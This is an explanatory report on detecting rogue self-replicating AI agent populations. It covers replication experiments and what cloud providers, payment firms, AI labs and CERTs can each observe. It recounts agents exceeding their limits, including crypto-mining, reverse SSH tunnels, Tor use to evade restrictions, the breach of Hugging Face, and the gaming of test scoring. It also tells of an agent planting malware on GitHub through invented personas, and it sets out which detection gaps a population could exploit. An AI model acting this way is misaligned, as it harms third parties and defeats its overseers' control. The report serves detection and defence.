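# Piecing together scattered signs of a rogue AI population across clouds, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs

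## Rogue AI populations and who would notice one

A rogue agent population is a group of AI agents that keeps running, and may copy itself, outside the control of any developer or operator. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the state of a task, picks an action such as a web request or a computer command, reads the result and picks again, for hours or days if nobody stops it. Most agents run under the account of a person or company that can switch them off, but a rogue population has no owner, or its owner can no longer shut it down.

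*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, distinguishes self-copying agents that people release on purpose from agents that begin to copy themselves on their own initiative. Either kind meets the definition of a rogue population once nobody can call the copies back. A criminal's network of hacked machines does not meet it while the criminal still controls the network, though a bank looking at a single account would struggle to tell the difference.

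Copying can also mean two things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its application code and its model weights, the large file of learned numbers that defines the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes a much lighter kind. Agents that run on OpenClaw, a free agent framework, take their character and aims from a few text files of about 50 kilobytes and send their questions to a model on a company's servers. To reproduce, such an agent only has to copy the text files to a new server and start the framework there. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so with her login while she sleeps. The same procedure becomes worrying when nobody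 is watching the copy.

The idea of a rogue AI population predates agents that could form one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote a dozen tasks to indicate whether a model could replicate and adapt by itself. GPT-4 with basic tooling completed a few of them, though not reliably, according to an older forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. AI developers have since given autonomous replication less weight in their release rules. Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that does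 not hold up a release. As a result, more of the work of noticing a rogue population falls to institutions outside the labs.

### What a population needs

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2025, broke autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of the machines afterwards. To work out who would notice a rogue population, it helps to list the things it would need: a model, compute, money, accounts and a way to communicate.

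An agent first needs a model, because without one it cannot choose its next action. It can buy access from an AI lab, but then every step it takes passes through the lab's servers. It can also run a model with open weights, which anyone may download, and then no lab sees anything. Stealing the weights of a closed model is the hardest route, and the agent would face the lab's security staff.

An agent needs machines to run on, which usually come from a cloud provider. How much computing power it needs depends on the model it uses. A light agent can run on a cheap server, or on a free one that some hosts offer. An agent that carries its own weights usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), and Air and colleagues put the rent for one able to run a capable 27-billion-parameter model at $1–2 an hour. Running one copy around the clock therefore costs $24–48 a day, and running a hundred costs $2,400–4,800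 a day.

The population needs money, which usually passes through a payment firm. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* asks whether an agent can earn a dollar an hour without interruption if a GPU costs a dollar an hour. A copy that earns less than its GPU costs eventually runs out of money and stops, while one that earns more can use the surplus to pay for another copy. Possible income sources range from gig work and donations to scams and new cryptocurrency tokens. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many early attempts by agents to fund themselves failed, though some succeeded.

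Renting compute and earning money both require accounts, and many accounts require proof of identity. In the RepliBench tests, models handled cloud sign-up pages and cryptocurrency transfers well but failed every time to fake a selfie and matching ID card for a simple identity check. UK AISI expected such checks to become easier to pass as image generators improved. An agent can also pay or persuade a person to complete the check for it.

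Finally, copies that divide work or share money need a channel between them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board during the 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The company that hosts such a channel has a record of it. If the agents broke into a machine to set it up, the machine's owner may report the break-in to a computer emergency response team (CERT).

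A population can avoid some of these encounters through its choice of model and machines. If it runs on open weights, no AI lab is in a position to notice it. If it runs on hacked machines, it pays no rent, so no payment firm sees a transfer, but the victims may report a break-in. Which institution sees it first depends on these choices, which outsiders can't predict.

### The four kinds of institution

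Cloud providers rent out computers by the hour. Amazon Web Services is the best known, and many smaller firms specialize in GPUs. A provider's abuse desk takes complaints about spam or hacking from its machines, passes them to the customer and suspends the account if the abuse continues. Much of this work begins with a complaint, so the desk may not notice an agent that does nothing to prompt one. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that, from outside, such an agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

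Payment firms include banks, card companies, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. They verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a duty called Know Your Customer, and use software to check transactions for fraud. When a transaction looks criminal, a financial firm must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities.

AI labs train models and sell access to them, monitor the traffic for misuse, and close offending accounts. Anthropic, for example, lists automatic monitoring of internal use of its coding agent, separate security monitoring, and a way for external users to report problems. But labs can monitor only their own servers, so they can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

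CERTs receive reports of security incidents, warn others who may be exposed and coordinate the response. Governments run national ones, and many large companies and universities have their own. CERTs depend on what victims choose to report, and most have no power to inspect anyone else's servers or bank accounts.

### Four dull records

An invented case shows how little each of them might have to go on. Suppose that in one month the four institutions make these entries:

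| Institution | Record | Everyday explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | A new customer rents one server and keeps it busy day and night | A small start-up |
| Payment firm | A recent account takes in dozens of small payments and spends nearly all of them on server rental | A freelancer who runs websites |
| AI lab | One customer's requests arrive at all hours, weekends included | A customer-service bot |
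| CERT | A dental practice reports that someone logged in with a stolen password and copied files to an outside address | Routine credential theft |

Each entry is a signal, meaning an observation that is more likely if a rogue agent population exists than if it doesn't. Each signal is also very weak because the base rate, which is how common rogue activity is before considering any signal, is low. Suppose a cloud provider opens 10,000 accounts like this one every month and one belongs to a rogue population. If staff investigated them all, 9,999 of the investigations would be wasted, so they sensibly investigate none.

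The entries also contain indicators, which are concrete items, such as an address, an account name or a stolen credential, that others can search for in their own records. The outside address in the dental practice's complaint belongs to the rented server. The card that paid for the server draws on the account with the dozens of small payments, and the AI lab's round-the-clock customer sends its requests from the same server. An indicator that appears in two institutions' records, and so links them, is called a shared identifier.

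Signal fusion means combining signals held by different institutions into one judgment. Joined together, the four entries describe a single operation that breaks into computers, earns money, pays for its own server and consults a language model at all hours, with no sign of a person. That justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that a rogue population exists, since a human thief running an ordinary agent could leave the same entries, and thieves are much more common. If a rogue population is responsible, its copies may spread before anyone connects the entries. For example, if the first entry dates from March 1 and someone recognizes the common cause on March 12, the assembly delay is eleven days.

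### What agents could do by late 2026

The need to prepare for this depends on how much of the process agents can already carry out. In 2025, UK AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families, and on 9 of them when given the hardest variants. The institute tested each ability separately, and it cautioned that a model with all the necessary abilities might still fail to combine them, though one that lacks any of them probably cannot replicate on its own.

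In May 2026, Palisade tested several steps of AI replication in a single task. Air and colleagues gave an agent one prompt and a server running a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, extract a login, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Neither model could access its own weights, so both copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 33% of runs.

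The same group then started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Three companies had rented out the four servers, so in a real outbreak no single provider's records would have covered the whole chain.

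The researchers acknowledge that the targets were easy to attack. Each had one easy flaw and no defenses, each stored a login where real applications rarely keep one, and the prompt named the machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to *The Guardian*, according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would be very noticeable. That is a good objection for an ordinary office network, but it is weaker for a GPU cloud, where customers routinely move files that large.

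A second experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), involved more machines. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying step, where agents often fail, and left the agents to break into machines themselves. Copying then worked on 88% of the machines the agents had broken into, and one run spread to 27 machines over five generations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that over fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4. The researchers made the network vulnerable on purpose and did not try to optimize the worm for stealth. Hacked machines with GPUs could run the model for copies on weaker machines, so a worm of this kind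 could operate largely without an AI lab.

The newest test, from October 2026, used household hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report for Anthropic that a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, far too slow for most work. On a simulated network of eight Android devices, the larger open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect these models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A population on such devices might take days to double, and there would be no central point from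 which to shut it off.

Critics of the setup include Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the target machines required no login, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman concede the point about the login and call the result an upper bound because of it. It also notes that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

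All three experiments of 2026 measured whether agents can copy themselves when told to, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would try without being told. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested attempted replication under operational pressure, but also note that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. The agents in the three experiments didn't have to earn money because they took over machines instead of renting them, so there is much less evidence that agents can support themselves than that they can copy themselves.

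As of October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue agent population. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who wrote that month, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." In May, O'Reilly had said that, as far as he knew, no one had released malware in the wild that copies a language model from machine to machine. The Anthropic researchers were describing what models can do, and neither statement amounts to a search of the places where a small, quiet population would leave traces. How reassuring the statements are therefore depends on how likely a cloud, a payment firm, an AI lab or a CERT would be to recognize such a population.

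## What clouds, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs can each see

Clouds keep records to bill customers, payment firms to stop fraud and satisfy regulators, AI labs to enforce their terms of use, and CERTs to help victims. None of them keeps records to find rogue agents, so most of what they hold is only indirectly useful for finding a rogue population.

The lifespan of the useful records is also poorly documented. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, found that the technical literature describes which traces an agent can produce but doesn't establish how many survive in practice or how soon they are deleted.

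### Clouds

A cloud provider knows who opened an account and how they paid, and it logs every command to create or delete a server. It can also record network flows, meaning which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. It doesn't normally look inside a customer's server, and encryption hides the content of most traffic. By default, Amazon Web Services lets customers view the last 90 days of the command log, and billing records last for years. Flow records take up far more space, and providers have no common rule for how long to keep them.

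A copy that runs its own weights would appear in a cloud's records as a GPU rental that never pauses. Large clouds usually make new customers apply before they can rent many GPUs, so a growing population would also leave a series of requests for higher limits. Start-ups whose chatbots are gaining users make the same requests, as do thieves who mine cryptocurrency with stolen cards. Because clouds have long dealt with such thieves, their staff would probably treat a suspicious account as payment fraud and close it, which would stop that copy without anyone learning that it was an AI.

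If a population kept all its servers in one account, a single suspension would end it, so it has a reason to open several. Accounts under common control often share a card, a recovery email or the cryptographic key used to log in to the servers. But web agencies that manage sites for many clients also share these for legitimate reasons, and some criminals open free-trial accounts in bulk. A provider can compare only its own accounts, which is little help with a chain like Palisade's that crosses several companies.

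An agent's outbound traffic depends on its type. Copying a model to a new server moves tens of gigabytes at once, which a cloud provider can notice, although backups and ordinary model downloads are just as large. A light agent that rents its model from a lab can copy itself without a noticeable transfer, but it has to contact the lab at every step. The provider can see that contact but can't read it. A copy that searches for machines to break into is easier to spot, and its traffic is the most likely to bring a complaint to the abuse desk. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected a spreading agent to leave traffic resembling a swarm of bots.

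Resellers create a further gap. Some companies rent servers from a large cloud and sublet them, which makes the reseller the cloud's customer of record. The cloud can see the machines but not the person or agent using them.

### Payment firms

Payment firms keep records longer than clouds, AI labs or CERTs do. US law requires banks to keep most transaction and identity records for five years. A bank also knows which device a customer logs in from and where each payment went. But a card payment to a cloud provider shows only the provider's name and the amount, with nothing about the server it paid for.

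Opening an account is the hardest step for an agent, so it is a good place to look for one. A population that tried to open its own accounts might leave a run of failed identity checks, or several applications from one device with different faces. Ordinary identity fraudsters leave the same traces in great numbers. A fraud team would have no reason to ask whether a person was behind an application, since it would reject it either way.

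An agent could avoid the check by using a mule, a person who lets someone else's money pass through their account. Some mules take a cut, and others believe they are doing a legitimate job. Banks look for quiet accounts that suddenly receive many payments and pass them on within hours. This pattern is a good sign of laundering, but it does little to identify rogue agents because nearly all mules work for human criminals. Even if the bank questions a mule, the mule may know the employer only as a name in a chat window.

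Stablecoins are cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Any program can create a wallet to hold them without an identity check. Transfers stay indefinitely on a public ledger, which lists wallets but not their owners. An exchange learns the owner's identity, real or faked, only when someone trades the tokens for ordinary money. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* warned that analysts risk overestimating what such a ledger reveals about a specific agent. Transfers at all hours don't by themselves indicate a rogue AI, because trading bots have made them for years.

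Automated purchases used to look suspicious in themselves, but this is changing. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes that let an AI agent pay with its owner's card. When agents routinely buy things for people, an automated payment at 4 a.m. is normal. A payment firm could still check whether an agent's registered owner is reachable, which firms have had little reason to include in their fraud checks.

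The payments might also be small. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. US banks have to report suspicious activity once it adds up to $5,000, and one such agent would take 67 days to spend that much. A hundred of them would spend $7,500 a day, which would stand out in a single account but not if it were spread across a hundred.

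These points are inferences from how payments work, because there is hardly any evidence on what an agent's finances look like to a bank. Bollinger and colleagues describe the literature as limited and list financial traces as a priority for further research.

### AI labs

With every request, a lab that hosts a model receives the agent's instructions, its recent history and the results of its last action. No other institution routinely gets to read what an agent is doing. However, the lab may not keep these records for long. OpenAI's standard practice has been to keep API requests and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Some providers let enterprise customers switch off this logging, according to Bollinger and colleagues.

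Copies of a light agent would be fairly easy to link from these logs. The agent framework has to send each copy's text files to the model, so the lab would receive the same unusual passages from several seemingly unrelated accounts. Thousands of honest users also share templates, so the strength of this evidence depends on how distinctive the text is. The evidence also weakens if the copies rewrite their own files.

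Labs mostly rely on misuse classifiers, smaller models that score traffic for forbidden content such as instructions for an attack. These can work well when an agent is doing something forbidden. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, and judged the group to be backed by the Chinese state. Agents did 80–90% of the work in that campaign, according to a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). But if a rogue agent writes advertising copy for clients and pays its server bill, its requests would pass any such classifier.

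Each lab also sees only part of the activity of an agent that buys from more than one lab. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together. The researchers conclude that if attackers keep splitting their work this way, no single point of observation will collect enough data to detect them reliably.

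When an agent uses a stolen API key (the password a program uses to call a model), the lab attributes the agent's traffic to an honest customer. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR attributes the theft to outside attackers, but an agent using the same key would have left similar entries in the bill, and heavy use is not unusual for an organization that tests AI models.

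Labs watch their own agents much more closely than their customers' agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring. The lowest consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it works. Above them are a model that reviews the agent's activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. A population that started inside a lab would have to get past all of these layers, but AI also does most of the monitoring, which is a weakness. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that labs deploy internally, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. It calls for independent evaluators to test whether the monitors would detect a rogue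 deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### CERTs

A CERT holds the victim reports, complaints about abusive addresses, malware samples and lists of leaked passwords that others send it. CERTs have no common rule for how long to keep them. A CERT's advantage is that it hears from otherwise unconnected organizations. If a dental practice, a law firm and a university all report the same unusual break-in, the CERT may be the only body to receive all three reports.

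In June 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Ukraine's national CERT documented LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored hackers had used against Ukrainian targets. LAMEHUG queried a language model for its commands as it ran, instead of carrying them in its code. People controlled it, so it was not a rogue agent, but the case shows that a CERT with a sample of malware can discover that it uses a language model.

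A rogue population that spreads by breaking into servers would produce a series of reports about stolen logins. The clearest evidence on a server would be a model file and the software to run it, neither of which the owner installed. But someone stealing computing power to sell access to a model would leave the same files.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a rogue agent might also reveal itself by repairing the flaw it entered through, to keep other intruders out. Human attackers have done this for years, though Bollinger's team thinks the behavior has no direct analogue among them. The NOTROBIN malware, found in early 2020, blocked other intruders from the Citrix servers it had infected while keeping a way in for its own operators. A repaired flaw is therefore good evidence of an intruder, but it doesn't show whether the intruder is an AI or a human.

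Leaked credentials are easier to trace. People regularly publish API keys by accident in public code, and automated scanners find them within minutes. A CERT that learns of a leaked key can warn its owner, who can check whether anyone used it. But someone has to report the leak first, and victims often report late. METR, for example, published its account of a theft on August 31, five months after it happened.

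When an agent runs on a private machine, a report from someone it dealt with may be the only outside record that anything happened, as Bollinger and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Chan and colleagues. They add that reporting systems are designed for reports from humans, and that no government or industry body has committed to investigating the reports. A person has to notice something, understand it and decide to report it. Rogue agents that rent their servers and pay on time may never give anyone a reason to report them.

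### Twelve traces and their ratings

*Signals in the Noise* is the most systematic attempt so far to list what an outside observer could look for. The authors belong to a governance taskforce at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, cybersecurity, open-source intelligence and related fields, under a rule that allowed them to report what people said but not who said it. They then rated twelve traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would help:

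| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behavior | High | High |
| Far more thorough work than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Outbound traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
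| Unexpected outside connections, or copies appearing on other machines | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code activity, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security weaknesses of companies that sell agents | Medium | Medium |
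| Typical habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as favorite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd decision-making, such as replaying training data | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human keeps | Medium | Low (easily mimicked) |

The ratings cover two threats. One is an agent that escapes and gathers resources, which is close to a rogue population. The other is an authorized agent that gradually exceeds its role inside an institution such as a defense ministry. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second threat more urgent because it requires no new capability. That priority affects how useful the list is for detecting a rogue population.

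The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected the transcripts at the top of the table from public posts between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming among more than 183,000 transcripts, and the monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Each transcript exists because a user posted a conversation with an AI, but a rogue population has no user. Its customers or victims might also post, but they would see only the messages it chose to send them.

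Copies appearing on other machines are the trace closest to the definition of a rogue population, but this trace has the lowest feasibility unless a regulator can demand the data. In the dental practice example, the round-the-clock server and requests both belong in the bottom row. No trace on the list comes from a bank's transaction records.

Bollinger and colleagues put most weight on monitoring outbound traffic to the companies that host models. An interviewee who directs cybersecurity work called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today," and told them that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for some designs. Only a few companies run such clusters for the most capable models. An agent that relies on one of these models must send every step of its reasoning to one of those companies, which means looking up and connecting to a known address.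 Anyone monitoring the agent's network can see these connections, even though encryption hides their content.

Hosts of frontier models receive so much legitimate traffic, as the study acknowledges, that only unusual volume or timing would stand out. The study recommends the method to investigators who rely on public information, but they can't see which addresses a stranger's server contacts, whereas the server's cloud or network provider can.

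The argument also applies only to agents that need a frontier model. Several interviewees doubted that small local models posed a near-term threat, and one called those that run on hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart." Palisade's results weaken their case, because a model small enough to run on a single rented GPU copied itself. A population built on such a model would never need to contact a frontier lab.

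Some interviewees doubted the value of looking for technical signs of AI. A software engineer thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people when both use the same devices and websites, and recommended looking for harmful behavior regardless of who is behind it. An AI security engineer recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal server behavior automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better. But nobody can write a signature for a rogue AI population until somebody has confirmed and studied one.

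The study states that its framework has not been tested against real incidents because none have been confirmed. It presents the traces as a foundation for research and proposes an international monitoring body. The ratings are best read as informed opinion about where to start looking.

### Two alerts from ordinary security monitoring

In two recent cases, AI agents under test did things that a rogue population would need to do. Both times, the first warning came from a general security system that was not designed to monitor AI.

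The first case involved ROME, a coding agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* describes it as an open-source model with 30 billion parameters. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning, including probes of the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

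The team at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting those actions itself, and none of its tasks required them.

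ROME had diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts inside a server and lets an outside computer send commands back in. Firewalls mainly block connections from outside, so such a tunnel can get around them. The researchers describe the behavior as a side effect of training that nobody requested. They responded by tightening restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

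The researchers could still stop the training at any time, so ROME never became a rogue agent. They recognized the cause by comparing Alibaba Cloud's alerts with the AI team's logs, since neither was enough alone. The comparison was easy because the two teams belonged to related organizations. If the same firewall had flagged an unrelated customer, Alibaba Cloud would have seen only what looked like a hacked server mining cryptocurrency, one of the most common incidents it handles.

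The second case happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents try to solve hacking challenges. It did 122 runs with seven models. To measure their full ability, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

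In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook a public software project on GitHub for part of the challenge and tried to insert malicious code into it. It opened a GitHub account, submitted the code as a proposed change, invented other people to support the change, and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog summary of AISI's technical report, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the run. Mythos 5 planned to post a comment from its second account a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the comment would look independent.

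AISI's security team first noticed a problem on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The people running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The out-of-scope actions had begun on July 25, so the agents had up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI acknowledges that it had built nothing to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it caught the traffic through general monitoring after the fact.

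GitHub had another part of the evidence, the agent's accounts. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had examined the code and warned the project's maintainer that it contained malware. The agent then used its second account to discredit him. To Demir and the maintainer, all this would have looked like the work of a dishonest human programmer.

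One agent also posted messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This is a small example of separate copies coordinating through a public website, where anyone could read the messages.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. The agents were pursuing the task they had been given, some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, and it is unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real. The agents didn't try to break out of the test environment. By October 1, AISI had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and was resuming most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

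The speed of AISI's response is encouraging, but it depended on the institute owning both the machine and the transcripts. After noticing a strange connection, its staff could read the agent's reasoning without asking anyone's permission. A cloud provider that received the same Tor alert about a customer's server would have had no transcripts to read. Many people use Tor for privacy, so a provider that investigated every Tor user would find very few agents. An agent that did nothing as conspicuous as mining cryptocurrency or using Tor might not have set off either alert.

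### What all four miss

None of the four institutions routinely records whether anyone is still in charge of an agent. Suppose a freelancer sets up an agent that finds its own clients, then dies, and the agent keeps earning enough to pay its bills. The cloud provider still has a customer in good standing, the payment firm has a verified account holder, and the lab has a paying user. The CERT has no report because nobody has suffered a break-in.

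An open-weight model on a privately owned computer leaves even fewer traces, since it involves no lab, cloud account or rental payment. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that close to zero are visible from outside. The agent's web traffic can look like that of a person browsing. Refusals are also less of an obstacle, because people publish versions of open models with the safety training removed or weakened. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 collections of such models, in which the modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

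When copies run on hacked machines, the owners might report the break-in. A company will probably notice missing capacity on its expensive GPUs or a higher electricity bill, but a household whose TV box has become slow is unlikely to contact a CERT. If one hacked GPU machine runs the model for copies on weaker devices, as in the worm experiment, a single unreported break-in could keep many copies running.

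A population that stayed hidden by using only household devices would run very slowly. At the speed of Zhou and Freeman's linked TV boxes, an agent would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, roughly 1/150 as many as the highly active agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe. To go faster, the population would have to rent GPUs, buy access to a hosted model or break into better machines, and each would put it back in the records of at least one institution.

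## Two cases from 2026 in which the evidence was scattered

Alibaba Cloud and AISI could each explain their odd alerts because one organization, or two related ones, held both the alert and the agent's logs. In two other cases from 2026, the evidence was spread among companies and people who had no reason to share it with each other. These were the intrusion at the model host Hugging Face and an incident on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. The agents in both cases belonged to OpenAI, which could still shut them down, so neither group was a rogue population. But the outsiders who found their traces could not tell whether the agents had an owner, or who it was.

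### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in environments with little or no internet access. To let the agents install software, it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May 2026. On May 12, one agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed for its task. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

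Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The same day, other agents created a dataset and a small web application on Hugging Face, using login tokens already exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion. Still, Hugging Face's servers held traces of OpenAI's agents more than six weeks before the intrusion, mixed in with ordinary users' uploads.

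On June 27, a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and also found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may be why it didn't alarm them.

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. After an alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the system offline that day, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

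Each time, the staff on duty dealt with the part of the problem they faced. The June responders knew about the message board, but even after the July outage, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response were unaware of it or of why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The evidence was scattered within OpenAI before any of it left the company, even though OpenAI owned all the records and needed nobody's permission to combine them.

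OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from replaying an incident whose signs the company now knows, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident.

### The intrusion, July 8 to 16

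On July 8, agents in a new round of ExploitGym tests got out of their test environment and set up another message board. Wijk and colleagues (two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research) later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They estimate that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board by July 13.

Many of these agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, such as learning how the scoring worked from private files at Hugging Face.

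About 700 agents joined the attack. As it accelerated on Saturday, July 11, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part soon after encountering it. By July 13 they had run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity had begun to fall on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. OpenAI was not yet aware of the attack, and the reviewers don't know why so many runs ended at once.

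Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole attack. They did not know who was behind it or which model it used. They thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one without safeguards. In fact, an unreleased research model inside an AI lab had done most of the work while taking a test that its developer had set.

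One or more AI labs had already briefly held samples of the attack data. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' safety filters blocked them as attempted misuse by a customer. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

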